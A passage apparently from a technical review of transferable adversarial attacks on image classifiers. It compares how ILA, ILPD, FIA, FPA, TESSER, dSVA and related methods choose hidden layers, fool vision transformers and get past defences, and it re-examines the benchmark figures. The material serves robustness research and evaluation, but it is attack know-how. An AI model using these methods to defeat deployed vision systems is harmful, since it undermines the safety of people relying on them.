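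They explain the peak as the point where features stop describing the data and become specific to how one model classifies it. To test this, they compared the small classifiers' scores at each layer with the surrogate's final scores on 500 images. Agreement was low in the early layers. Some rise was inevitable because the last layer tested is the logits themselves, so the main evidence is that agreement rose sharply just after the best layer in all three surrogates.

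The best layer to attack may depend on the small classifiers as well as the surrogate. In the later paper, which gave the classifiers a convolutional design, the best single layer in DenseNet-121 was the eighteenth of 24 in the third dense block, whereas earlier it had been the end of that block. The later search tested both layers, but on only 200 images.

### A selection rule that needs no victim

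Huang and colleagues wanted to choose ILA's layer using the surrogate alone. Their rule has four steps:

1. Run ILA once for each candidate layer.
2. Pass the resulting images through the surrogate and compare them with the baseline attack's images at every layer l, using the ratio ‖h_l(x″) − h_l(x)‖ / ‖h_l(x′) − h_l(x)‖. Here x″ is ILA's image and x′ is the baseline's.
3. Plot the average ratio against depth, with one curve for each attacked layer.
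4. Choose the latest attacked layer whose curve still has a peak.

Suppose ILA at layer 3 of a five-layer network gives ratios of 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 1.5 and 1.3. The curve peaks at layer 3, where ILA's discrepancy is nearly double the baseline's. If ILA at layer 4 gives 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2, and layer 5 gives a similarly flat curve, the rule selects layer 3.

For ResNet18, the rule selects index 4, the end of the third stage. This was the best layer to attack for all three victims with each of four baselines: I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that makes the surrogate misclassify the image. For SENet18 and DenseNet-121, attacking the selected layer left victim accuracy at most 0.4 percentage points higher than attacking the best layer.

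GoogLeNet is the exception. The rule selects index 9, the eighth of GoogLeNet's nine Inception modules, but with I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, index 3 was better for all three victims, by only 0.4 to 1.3 points. Layers a quarter and nine tenths of the way through the network therefore gave almost the same result, which is hard to reconcile with a single peak in the middle.

With DeepFool as the baseline, index 9 was the best layer for every victim. The best layer therefore depends on the attack that supplies the guide. Oddly, Huang and colleagues drew the curves using I-FGSM, the baseline for which the selected layer was wrong. The selected layer fell furthest short of the best one, by 7.3 points, with Carlini–Wagner guides and DenseNet-121 as the victim. But all the Carlini–Wagner percentages are multiples of 1/96, so that gap is probably seven images out of 96.

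Huang and colleagues checked the rule on the same four networks they derived it from, so it has had only a limited test. They also read the peaks from a graph and don't define a peak numerically. In the 2018 version, which used the flexible loss, the rule selected index 7 for DenseNet-121 instead of 6. With I-FGSM guides, that layer was 0.8 to 1.4 points worse than the best one.

The reason for choosing the latest peak also changed. In 2018, it was that the added disturbance resembles random noise and later layers dampen it, so it should enter as late as possible. This fits poorly with the measurements of Liao and colleagues, in which adversarial changes grew through the layers. The 2019 paper instead explained the choice by three factors.

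### Three factors behind ILA's peak

The first factor is how closely the guide, the I-FGSM direction, matches the best transfer direction. ILA's experiments with a multi-fool perturbation showed that the match is closer at deeper layers, which favours attacking a later layer.

Late layers also suit ILA better because its objective is linear in the features, which means it treats the decision boundary as a flat surface at right angles to the guide. Many non-linear layers separate an early layer's features from the logits, so the real boundary there can curve a great deal. Fewer remain after a deeper layer, so the flat approximation is more accurate.

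The third factor makes attacks on deeper layers less successful. At the last hidden layer, the surrogate's boundary between two classes is exactly flat, because only a linear layer follows. Huang and colleagues imagine a "true" boundary, given by the majority vote of many networks, which is probably more curved. If so, ILA's approximation fits the surrogate better than it fits the other networks. Success rises with depth while the first two factors dominate and falls once the third outweighs them.

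This account also justifies the selection rule in a new way. At a peak, ILA changed the features much more than I-FGSM did, so the features could still be moved further after I-FGSM. Choosing the latest peak gives a layer where this is true and where the rest of the network is as linear as possible.

To test the third factor, Huang and colleagues added three linear layers to ResNet18 just before its final layer. They compared a version with activation functions after the new layers to one without. ILA's performance fell less steeply near the output in the version with activations, as expected from the third factor.

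The result is weaker than it looks. The activations also made ILA worse earlier in the network, so that version had less performance to lose. The experiment used only one surrogate design and did not measure how curved the majority boundary is, which the argument depends on. Huang and colleagues conclude only that extreme linearity "is associated with" poor performance.

Linear layers could also weaken ILA for a different reason. If a layer multiplies the features by a matrix A, both the guide v and the new discrepancy Δ pass through it, and ILA's objective changes from v · Δ to

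(Av) · (AΔ) = vᵀAᵀAΔ

The new objective gives more weight to the directions that A amplifies and none to those it removes. Because the surrogate learned A for its own classes, this could make the attack more specific to the surrogate, even though the path to the logits was already linear. A proper test of the third factor would separate these two effects, for instance by adding a layer that only rotates the features. A rotation leaves v · Δ unchanged, so any loss in performance would need another cause.

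### An attack that hardly depends on the layer

Li and colleagues moved ILPD's split through ResNet-50, from the stem (the first convolutional stage) to the last of the 16 blocks. Splitting at any of the first eleven positions, from the stem to the third block of the third stage (about 63% of the way through), gave an average success rate above 53% on the 13 ImageNet victim models. Splitting at the stem gave 53.12%, more than any competing attack in the main comparison.

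For its main results, ILPD split the network at the end of the second stage and improved on I-FGSM by 35 points. Splitting at the stem instead reduced that improvement by only about 4 points, even though the stem's features are little more than filtered edges and colours.

If an attack with its split at the stem transfers this well, neither of the usual reasons for avoiding early layers can be decisive. Wang and colleagues argue that these layers have not yet learned the object's important features, and Zhang and colleagues argue that low-level features have less influence on the output.

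The second of Huang and colleagues' factors explains the difference better. ILA, FIA and NAA replace the classifier g with a fixed linear function, which is a poor approximation when the split is early and g contains most of the non-linear network. ILPD keeps g, so it avoids this problem. Consistent with this, ILPD's lead over ILA++ and NAA was especially large at the lower layers.

If the split came before the stem, h(x) would simply be x. ILPD would then calculate its gradient on an image with a weakened perturbation,

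x + (x′ − x)/γ

and apply the result to the fully perturbed image x′. This would no longer be a hidden-layer attack at all. The stem is only a short step from this case, which suggests that much of ILPD's benefit comes from taking gradients closer to the clean image. The Gaussian noise that Li and colleagues added to the clean image may account for some of the rest. Running ILPD on the pixels, with and without the noise, would show how much the hidden layer contributes.

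ILPD's success seems to fall when the split is at one of the last few positions, since the 53% minimum applies only to the first eleven. Late features need not be specific to the surrogate for this to happen. When the split follows the last block, h contains nearly all the non-linear layers, and ILPD computes gradients there at the fully perturbed image, as I-FGSM does. The weakened features can then correct the gradient at the logits but not the patterns of active neurons in those layers, which Li and colleagues identified as the other source of divergence.

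The sweep therefore supports using middle layers only for objectives that replace the rest of the network with something simpler, and how deep the layer needs to be depends on the replacement. The evidence comes mainly from one ImageNet surrogate, although ILPD also beat its competitors at every position tested on a CIFAR-10 VGG-19.

### Several layers at once

An attacker can also combine layers, but trying every combination would take too long. For the multi-layer Feature Distribution Attack, Inkawhich and colleagues used a greedy search. They started with the best single layer, then repeatedly added the layer that improved the attack most, until the gains levelled off at five layers. The table shows targeted success rates (%) as they added layers, with and without the surrogate's output loss.

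| Hidden layers | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | With output loss | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | With output loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4 | 40.3 | 20.4 | 37.4 |
| 2 | 28.4 | 51.7 | 22.3 | 40.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 55.2 | 22.2 | 41.7 |
| 4 | 38.1 | 57.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| 5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 44.4 | 50.1 |

With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, adding the second and third layers to the attack raised the success rate by almost nothing, but adding the fourth nearly doubled it. The fourth was the only one of the five layers in the last dense block. When the attack also included the output loss, the fourth layer added only 7.7 points, so the layer and the output loss seem to supply some of the same information about how the surrogate reaches its final prediction.

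Without either, the altered images could resemble the target class almost perfectly at middle layers but lose much of that resemblance in the last few. Adding an early layer strengthened the resemblance at early layers in both the surrogate and the victim. This suggests that combining depths helps because the later layers then undo less of the change.

Like the best single layer, the best set of layers depends on the training data. For the ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, the best five layers ranged from the second stage to the end of the third. For the one trained on 15 classes, they were consecutive blocks near the output. An evaluator who copies published layer numbers to a network trained on other data may therefore attack the wrong part of it.

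### Choosing a layer for an unknown victim

An evaluator can choose a layer by first testing the attack on networks they control, using one as the surrogate and another as a stand-in victim. They try the surrogate's layers in turn, fix the best one and only then attack the real victim. Inkawhich and colleagues recommend this because the curve of success by layer hardly changed shape with the victim in either the Activation Attack or the Feature Distribution Attack experiments. Gao and colleagues saw the same stability. The greedy search needed only 200 images, so this testing can require little data.

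The victim models in those experiments were convolutional networks, mostly trained on the same data as the surrogate. It is sensible to test against several stand-in victims of different designs and choose a layer that works reasonably well on all of them. The evaluator should repeat this test after changing the attack, the baseline that supplies a guide, the training data or the goal, since the best layer changed with each of these.

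If no stand-in is available, the surrogate can still narrow the choice of layer. In the *Supplemental Material* to the Activation Attack paper, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) tried this on photographs of house numbers. They looked for layers where images of different digits had well-separated features. Among those, they favoured the ones where the attack moved the image far along the two directions in which the clean data vary most, but not far in overall pixel distance.

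The layers chosen this way beat every baseline on all five victims for each of three surrogates. With VGG-19, the average targeted success rate was 81.0%, compared with 73.7% for the best baseline. The other layers were not swept, so the test shows that the method finds a good layer but not that it finds the best one. For MobileNetV2, the method left two neighbouring candidate layers, which performed almost identically on ResNet-50 (72.7% and 72.6%).

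ILA's peak rule is another option for that attack, provided the evaluator also tries an earlier layer in case the surrogate behaves like GoogLeNet. Someone who can run only one attack and cannot test it beforehand would do better with ILPD, splitting the network somewhere in its first half, where a poor choice of layer does little harm.

Evaluators with access to the victim model can measure the attack's success rate on it at each layer. They should report both the rate at a layer chosen beforehand, which estimates what an attacker without that access could achieve, and the rate at the best layer, which shows how much more successful the attacker could be with a good guess. Huang and colleagues' ImageNet comparison reported only the best-layer rate.

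## Transfer between convolutional networks and vision transformers

An attack tuned on convolutional surrogates can fail when the target is a vision transformer. In *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, Wu and Luo (2025) tested transfer from a ResNet-50 surrogate using 5,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Images made with MI-FGSM fooled DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, 58.62% of the time, but fooled ViT-B only 6.82% of the time and MLP-Mixer 11.58%. MLP-Mixer splits the image into patches as a transformer does, but combines them with fully connected layers instead of attention.

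Attacks transfer more easily from vision transformers to convolutional networks than the other way round. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that every attack did much better from ViT-B/16 to Inception-v3 than from Inception-v3 to ViT-B/16. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2023 benchmark when they combined random changes to the image with SGM, an attack that favours gradients through a network's shortcuts. Images made on ResNet-50 reduced the accuracy of four transformers to 37–48%, while images made on ViT-B reduced that of five convolutional networks to 28–37%. ResNet-50 was still a much better surrogate against older convolutional networks, reducing VGG-19's accuracy to 2.7%, but ViT-B's results varied less from victim to victim.

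### Shuffling the surrogate's features

Wu and Luo attribute the transfer gap to the small image area that each early-layer neuron in a convolutional network responds to, whereas a transformer's attention connects distant patches from the first layer. Their Feature Permutation Attack keeps the classification loss and the steps of I-FGSM, but moves activations to new positions in some of the surrogate's feature maps at each iteration. FPA-R shuffles positions at random, while FPA-N swaps each activation with one of its four neighbours. Neither version adds parameters or arithmetic operations.

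The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of attacks crafted on ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The last row comes from Li and colleagues, whose I-FGSM results are within two percentage points of Wu and Luo's on all these victim models.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | ViT-B | Swin-B | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 49.4 | 43.3 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| DIM | 70.3 | 67.9 | 10.5 | 11.1 | 15.7 |
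| FPA-R | 66.6 | 56.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 | 18.5 |
| FPA-N | 75.4 | 70.3 | 25.4 | 25.8 | 30.2 |
| ILPD | 90.7 | 88.1 | 20.4 | 26.9 | 29.8 |

FPA-N raises the attack success rate nearly sixfold on ViT-B, but it also raises the rate on DenseNet-121, so the gap between the two models remains about 50 percentage points. Combining FPA-N with DIM raises the rate to 29.7% on ViT-B and 33.2% on Swin-B.

These results don't fit the explanation well. FPA-N moves each activation by only one position, which creates hardly any long-range connections, yet it beats the random shuffle (FPA-R), which does create them. The comparison is confounded, because FPA-N also acts at an earlier block and changes about 30% of the channels on average, compared with 6% for FPA-R. A simpler possibility is that the swaps work like the interference in Clean Feature Mixup, which favours perturbations that remain effective when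 the features are disturbed.

ILPD weakens the perturbation at a hidden layer before the classifier receives it. In the same experiments, it raised the success rate over I-FGSM by 16 points on ViT-B, 22 on Swin-B and 35 on ConvNeXt-B. ILA++ and NAA gained less on all three. ILPD performs about as well as FPA-N on non-convolutional victim models and much better on convolutional ones.

Attacks that don't search over pixels may transfer better to transformers. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent space of an image generator and reports an average success rate of 86.5% on four transformers, using a ResNet-50 surrogate, though this isn't directly comparable with the results of the pixel attacks above.

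### Architecture or training recipe?

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, but I-FGSM images from ResNet-50 fooled it about as rarely as they fooled MLP-Mixer, so the difference between convolution and attention may not fully explain the gap. ConvNeXt's architecture and training recipe both borrow from transformers, and either could explain this result. ILPD fooled ConvNeXt much more often than it fooled any of the four transformers, which suggests that convolution still makes some difference.

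Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, attacked 69 ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy with adversarial images made for one another, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. They then grouped the networks between which the images transferred well. The convolutional network ConvNeXt-T fell into the same group as the transformer Swin-T, along with other networks that begin by cutting the image into 4×4 patches. ResNet-50, which is also convolutional, fell into a different group.

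They also trained the same architecture in different ways. Their similarity score is the logarithm of the success rate averaged over both directions, so the table converts it back to approximate percentages.

| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 69 | 67 |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 57 | 68 |
| Training regime, such as augmentation or type of supervision | 26 | 31 |

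For pairs drawn from all 69 architectures, the figure is 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than training. However, changing only ResNet-50's training regime accounts for about four fifths of the percentage-point drop from 69% to 15%, and the 69 networks also differ in their training. ResNet-50's regimes included self-supervised learning, though, which is a bigger change than the difference between most classifiers' training recipes.

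Two other results also suggest that a surrogate's training affects transfer. ViT-B and DeiT-B share an architecture, but in Li and colleagues' benchmark, an attack that treats a transformer's blocks as an ensemble of classifiers reduced victims' accuracy to 35.9% with ViT-B as the surrogate and 18.6% with DeiT-B. *Defense That Attacks* found that attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates transferred better than those made on ordinary ones, both from convolutional networks to transformers and from transformers to convolutional networks.

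Architecture and training recipe both seem to affect transfer, but comparing ConvNeXt with ResNet-50 can't separate their effects because the two networks differ in both. Researchers could separate them by training each network with both recipes and attacking all four versions with the same images.

### Hidden features in a transformer

ViT-B turns a 224×224 image into 196 patch vectors, called tokens, and adds a class token that gathers information for the prediction. Each token has 768 numbers, so a block outputs about 151,000 activations, almost exactly the number of pixel values in the image.

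Inside a block, three learned matrices turn each token into a query q, a key k and a value v. Attention then replaces token i with a weighted average of the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of a query. The weight aᵢⱼ is large when query i matches key j, and the softmax makes each token's weights add up to 1. The block adds the result to the original token and normalises the sum. It then passes this through a small fully connected network and adds the network's output. An attacker can define a loss on the tokens, the queries, the keys, the values or the attention weights.

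Ordinary attacks use only the last class token. According to *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021), this ignores useful information in the earlier tokens and makes the adversarial images transfer poorly. Attacks designed for convolutional layers can use those tokens without much adaptation. The table gives results from Li and colleagues' benchmark, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and I-FGSM as the underlying attack. Each column represents a surrogate, and each figure is the average accuracy (%) that nine other networks retained, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

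| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | DeiT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 87.8 | 88.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 94.8 |
| NRDM | 82.2 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| ILA | 74.8 | 84.1 | 77.9 | 80.6 | 89.2 |
| FIA | 68.5 | 80.4 | 76.1 | 80.1 | 88.8 |
| NAA | 70.3 | 63.9 | 65.0 | 69.0 | 79.3 |

NRDM, which maximises feature distance in any direction, does better than I-FGSM on ResNet-50 but slightly worse on the other four surrogates. Attacks that choose a direction or weight the features still work on those four, and NAA does better from ViT-B than from ResNet-50. Much of these attacks' advantage over I-FGSM depends on I-FGSM being a weak baseline. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a combination of momentum and random image changes, NAA averaged 42.60% over ten surrogates, compared with 42.42% for the combination alone.

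### Making the tokens alike

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*, based their attack on a weakness of attention. Because it averages tokens, it tends to make them more alike from block to block, an effect known as feature collapse. A block's shortcuts partly counteract this. The Feature Diversity attack speeds up the collapse by reducing the spread of the tokens around their mean z̄:

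r = √( Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖² )

For the tokens (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), the mean is (1, 1) and r is 2. If all three became (1, 1), r would be 0 and the tokens would no longer differ between parts of the image. The attack minimises Σₖ (log rₖ)^β over several blocks k, where β controls how strongly the attack speeds up this collapse of the tokens to their mean. It needs no label and resembles Dispersion Reduction, which makes a convolutional feature map more uniform.

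Gao and colleagues measured r after the second normalisation in each block, just before the fully connected network. To choose the blocks, they compared a DeiT's layers using centred kernel alignment, found three groups of similar layers and attacked the middle group, layers 5 to 9. They did not use the middle group for ViT-L because they considered it too specific to the model.

The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 30 steps. The table shows fooling rates (%) for attacks crafted on CaiT-S, a deeper transformer. The PNA attack ignores the gradient through the attention weights.

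| Attack | DeiT-B | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MLP-Mixer | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 48.9 | 34.8 | 20.1 | 28.2 | 43.3 |
| PNA | 55.0 | 39.4 | 30.5 | 46.9 | 70.8 |
| Feature Diversity | 54.7 | 46.1 | 34.8 | 48.7 | 71.8 |
| Feature Diversity with MI-FGSM | 61.0 | 46.4 | 40.6 | 58.4 | 79.9 |

The attack clearly beats MI-FGSM, and its extra steps don't explain the gain, since the same settings improved the ordinary baselines by at most half a point. But PNA comes close, although it isn't designed to make tokens alike, and is slightly better on DeiT-B. The attack's clearest advantage over PNA is on the two ResNets. Measuring whether tokens in the victim models also become more alike would show whether the collapse itself transfers.

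Because the loss uses no labels, the adversarial images also work on other tasks. Those made on DeiT-B cut the mean average precision of DETR, a transformer-based object detector, from 44.0% to 15.5%. The overlap score of SegFormer, a segmentation network, fell from 78.6% to 29.6%.

### Scaling gradients by token

TESSER has no hidden-layer objective. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *TESSER*, attack the surrogate's classification output but use its tokens to decide how much of the gradient passes through each one. They take a token's length as a sign of its importance, rescale the lengths to α̂ between 0 and 1, and multiply token i's gradient by

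sᵢ = γ + λ(1 − α̂ᵢ), with γ = 0.5

They do this separately for the attention weights, for the queries, keys and values, and for the fully connected layers. They also scale down each module's gradients by a fixed factor and discard the attention gradients in the deepest blocks.

The formula contradicts their description of the scaling as preserving the gradients of important tokens and suppressing the rest. If λ is 0.5, for example, the formula gives the most important token a factor of 0.5 and the least important a factor of 1. Either the formula has a misprint or the attack favours background tokens, in which case its success would be evidence against the explanation.

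In the other part of TESSER, the attacker applies a slight Gaussian blur to the perturbed image at each step before the surrogate processes it. The blur reduces the effect of fine-grained noise on the loss and makes the perturbation smoother.

Guesmi and Shafique used four transformer surrogates, 1,000 photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten attack steps. The table shows their results averaged over the individual victim models, excluding the surrogate. ATT is an earlier attack that weakens a transformer's gradients regardless of which tokens matter.

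| Attack | Transformers | Ordinary convolutional networks | Adv. trained convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.8 | 36.4 | 21.1 |
| ATT | 80.4 | 67.6 | 43.8 |
| TESSER | 85.0 | 74.4 | 53.6 |

TESSER beats ATT by 4.6 points on transformers and 6.8 on ordinary convolutional networks, less than the 7.2 and 10.9 that Guesmi and Shafique report. Their transformer average includes the surrogate model for TESSER but not for ATT. ATT already achieves most of TESSER's gain over MI-FGSM, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that methods altering tokens, attention or gradients transfer well between transformers.

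In the main ablation, scaling only the attention gradients gave 61.1% on ordinary convolutional networks, and adding the fully connected layers raised this to 70.9%. That ablation doesn't vary the blur. The blur lowered the share of high-frequency energy in the perturbations from 52–55% to 45–47%, but this alone doesn't show that the blur helps them transfer.

*Season* (2026) attributes poor transfer from convolutional networks to transformers to a conflict between coarse and fine changes to the image, and optimises the two in perpendicular directions. Its results are a reason to be cautious about smoothing, because they indicate that smoothing attacks lose useful high-frequency changes, which the method can recover. The two papers study transfer in opposite directions, so both could be right.

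### Attacking self-supervised features

The surrogates in these attacks mostly learned from class labels. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues instead used two ViT-B networks, DINO and MAE, trained on unlabelled photographs. DINO learns to produce matching outputs for different views of the same photograph, which favours global shapes. MAE learns to fill in missing patches, which favours local texture.

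Their attack, dSVA, trains a generator on ImageNet to make both networks' features differ from the clean ones. With K for DINO's keys and Q for MAE's queries, the generator learns to minimise

λ · cos(S ⊙ K(x′), S ⊙ K(x)) + (1 − λ) · cos(S′ ⊙ Q(x′), S′ ⊙ Q(x)), with λ = 0.5

S and S′ are saliency maps, one for each network. They weight each patch by the average attention it receives from the class token in the clean image.

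Wu and colleagues chose these features by testing all the options on the victim models. Whole tokens were the worst choice for both networks, especially MAE. Success tended to rise with depth up to layer 10, the second-to-last layer, and then fell. That peak is just past layers 5 to 9, which Gao and colleagues attack. Choosing the settings on the victim models probably inflates the final results somewhat.

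The next table shows average fooling rates (%) for six convolutional networks, five transformers or hybrids, and six adversarially trained networks, all at a budget of 10/255. CDA trains its generator on class scores, while Beyond ImageNet Attack uses the cosine similarity of hidden features.

| Attack and surrogate | Convolutional | Transformers | MLP-Mixer | Adv. trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
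| CDA, DenseNet-169 | 85.9 | 41.0 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| CDA, supervised ViT-B | 84.7 | 63.6 | 80.6 | 61.1 |
| Beyond ImageNet Attack, supervised ViT-B | 34.5 | 13.2 | 40.7 | 23.0 |
| dSVA, DINO only | 78.8 | 45.9 | 78.8 | 63.1 |
| dSVA, MAE only | 83.4 | 48.1 | 56.6 | 46.3 |
| dSVA, both | 91.7 | 63.6 | 85.4 | 73.3 |

Using both networks works much better than using either alone. Against transformers, however, the full attack only ties with CDA from a supervised ViT-B, and it leads overall because it does better against the other victim models. Attacks using DINO's features work far better against adversarially trained networks than those using MAE's, which would make sense if those networks rely more on shape than on fine texture.

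Wu and colleagues ran dSVA's feature loss on a supervised ViT-B under the same conditions as on DINO and MAE, and both self-supervised models beat it on every victim. This is good evidence that self-supervised hidden features transfer better under that loss. But a supervised transformer can be a good surrogate even if its hidden features are a poor target, because an attack can use its class scores instead. CDA does this, and with the same ViT-B as surrogate it beat the DINO-only attack on 11 of the 12 victims without adversarial training and the MAE-only attack on 10.

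The full attack's advantage could also come simply from using two surrogates. A fairer baseline would be a generator trained on the class scores of two supervised transformers.

A self-supervised transformer also produced more transferable adversarial images in an experiment without a hidden-layer loss. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) used PGD, which is I-FGSM from a random starting point, with a budget of about 8/255. Images made on a DINO ViT-B lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.7% to 48.5%, while those made on a supervised ViT-B lowered it to 59.7%. In the other direction, images made on ResNet-50 lowered the DINO network's accuracy by 9.5 points and the supervised network's by 5.3. Because the test included only one supervised transformer, some of the difference may come from how that network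 was trained rather than from its use of labels.

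## How the attacks compare under one protocol

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers differ in surrogate, victims, budget and number of steps. The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues fixes these settings. Every untargeted attack takes ten steps of 1.6/255, within a budget of 16/255, on the same 1,000 photographs, resized to 224×224 pixels. The surrogate is ResNet-50. Attacks that change the objective use MI-FGSM for their steps unless they have their own update rule.

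The seven ordinary victims are three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The other five have defences. One is adversarially trained, and another uses randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. The remaining three clean the image before classifying it, using the denoiser of Liao and colleagues, a purifying network called NRP, or a diffusion model.

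The table shows success rates in per cent. The two columns of averages exclude the surrogate.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Seven ordinary victims | Adv. trained victim | All five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 19.6 | 39.7 | 24.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 34.3 | 40.6 | 31.5 |
| ILA++ | 63.6 | 21.7 | 8.3 | 30.2 | 39.3 | 25.8 |
| ILA | 68.7 | 33.4 | 12.8 | 38.1 | 40.0 | 29.4 |
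| FIA | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 31.8 |
| NAA | 61.6 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 40.4 | 40.3 | 31.9 |
| DANAA | 86.3 | 69.9 | 23.4 | 57.7 | 43.4 | 43.0 |
| RPA | 85.8 | 76.3 | 35.9 | 65.3 | 45.0 | 46.2 |
| ILPD | 87.4 | 72.2 | 44.6 | 69.7 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| P2FA | 97.9 | 84.0 | 43.7 | 79.6 | 43.9 | 48.8 |
| BFA | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 80.7 | 44.6 | 52.3 |

The feature-level attacks vary widely in strength, and the weaker ones perform much like MI-FGSM. ILA++ does worse than MI-FGSM on average, and ILA, FIA and NAA beat MI-FGSM by only 4 to 6 points on the ordinary victims, while BFA more than doubles its success rate. Newer attacks aren't always stronger. TAP, from 2018, fooled VGG-16 more than 93% of the time, well ahead of the newer FIA, but it fooled ViT only 15.2% of the time.

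Wang and colleagues conclude that refining the feature weights "consistently outperforms the baseline FIA". That holds for RPA, DANAA and FMAA (which averaged 52.5% on the ordinary victim models), but hardly for NAA, which beats FIA by one point on average and does almost ten points worse on VGG-16. NAA also fooled its own surrogate model only 84.7% of the time, so its settings may not have suited this ResNet-50.

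Several of the printed averages do not match the rows they summarise. ILA's printed average is 37.7%, just below MI-FGSM's 38.3%, but its 13 scores average 39.4%, which puts it above. FIA's printed average is 38.6%, but the actual mean is 41.0%. These errors are small, but they change the order among the weaker attacks.

### Why FIA and ILA gain so little

Much of the conflict between these ILA results and earlier ones comes from the choice of baseline. The original experiments showed the largest gains over I-FGSM, and ILA nearly doubles I-FGSM's average here too, from 19.6% to 38.1%. But adding momentum alone raises I-FGSM's average to 34.3%, which leaves ILA only 3.8 percentage points ahead.

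The gain over a plain baseline also appears in a separate benchmark, BlackboxBench. On its CIFAR-10 leaderboard, ILA averages about 35% on eight networks, excluding the one that appears to be the surrogate, compared with about 14% for what seems to be ILA's baseline.

The drop in FIA's lead over MI-FGSM is harder to explain. In FIA's original experiments, the lead averaged 23 points with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and 37 with Inception-v3, but in the 2026 benchmark it averages 5. The original experiments also used MI-FGSM, ten steps of 1.6/255 and a budget of 16/255, so these settings can't account for the drop. The wider range of victim models explains part of it, since FIA does not improve transfer to ViT, but even on VGG-16 the lead is only 13 points.

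The surrogate's weights are a plausible cause. Wang and colleagues note that torchvision, a widely used library of pre-trained networks, now supplies ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, which makes the networks more robust. They recommend these newer weights and presumably used them. FGSM fools the benchmark's ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time, even with full access to the model and a budget of 16/255.

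Attacks without a hidden-layer objective also transfer badly in the benchmark, which suggests that the shared set-up is partly responsible. In the ILPD experiments of Li and colleagues, I-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 22.1% of the time with a budget of 8/255, compared with 17.7% in the 2026 benchmark with twice that budget. MI-FGSM succeeded 30.4% of the time in the ILPD experiments and 37.4% in the benchmark, a small gain for a doubled budget. Li and colleagues also used a ResNet-50, but they ran 100 steps. Step count is probably not the main reason for MI-FGSM's result, because raising the number of steps from 10 to 40 slightly weakened the attack in the FIA paper's supplement.

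Too few steps could still weaken ILA and ILA++, whose published versions take about ten steps to produce the guide before the second stage begins. If both stages must fit into ten steps, ILA++ also has fewer records for its regression, which might explain why it does worse than ILA on all 12 victim models in the 2026 benchmark.

The weights and steps cannot fully explain FIA's poor result, however. RPA has the same objective and differs mainly in how it masks the image. In other tests, it beat FIA by at most 6 points on ordinary convolutional victims, but in the 2026 benchmark it wins by 26 points on average and by 36 on Inception-v3. Something must therefore have hurt FIA in particular. The attacked layer or the mask probability may have been a poor choice for the surrogate, or FIA's scattered black pixels may produce less useful gradients on a surrogate trained with heavy augmentation.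 Running FIA and RPA at several layers, with both the old and new weights, would separate these explanations.

Two practical details matter less. Wang and colleagues advise saving adversarial images as ordinary files before testing them, because some studies test unrounded pixel values that image files can't store. Rounding changes a pixel value by at most half a level, while the attack can change it by up to 16, so rounding alone should have little effect. JPEG compression can weaken attacks much more. The victim's resizing and cropping also weaken attacks slightly. When Li and colleagues restored these steps in an earlier benchmark, the victims' average accuracy under I-FGSM rose from 86.16% to 87.79%.

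### A stronger starting point

That earlier benchmark, TA-Bench (2023), uses 5,000 photographs that all ten of its networks classify correctly. Each network is in turn the surrogate for attacks on the other nine. The attacks take 100 steps of 1/255, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Li and colleagues tuned each attack's settings for every surrogate on 500 separate images, so a badly chosen layer is less likely to distort the results than in a benchmark that uses default settings.

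With I-FGSM as the starting point, TA-Bench's results agree with those of the original papers. ILA, ILA++, FIA and NAA all beat I-FGSM with all ten surrogates. ILA++ also beats ILA with all ten, which is the opposite of the 2026 result.

Li and colleagues then searched for a stronger starting point among combinations of optimisers and random changes to the image. The best combination adds uniform noise, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image at random, and takes steps with a form of momentum. The next table shows the results of adding hidden-layer objectives to this combination. It gives the victims' remaining accuracy in per cent, averaged over the ten surrogates, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The last two columns come from a second set of tests that limited the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.

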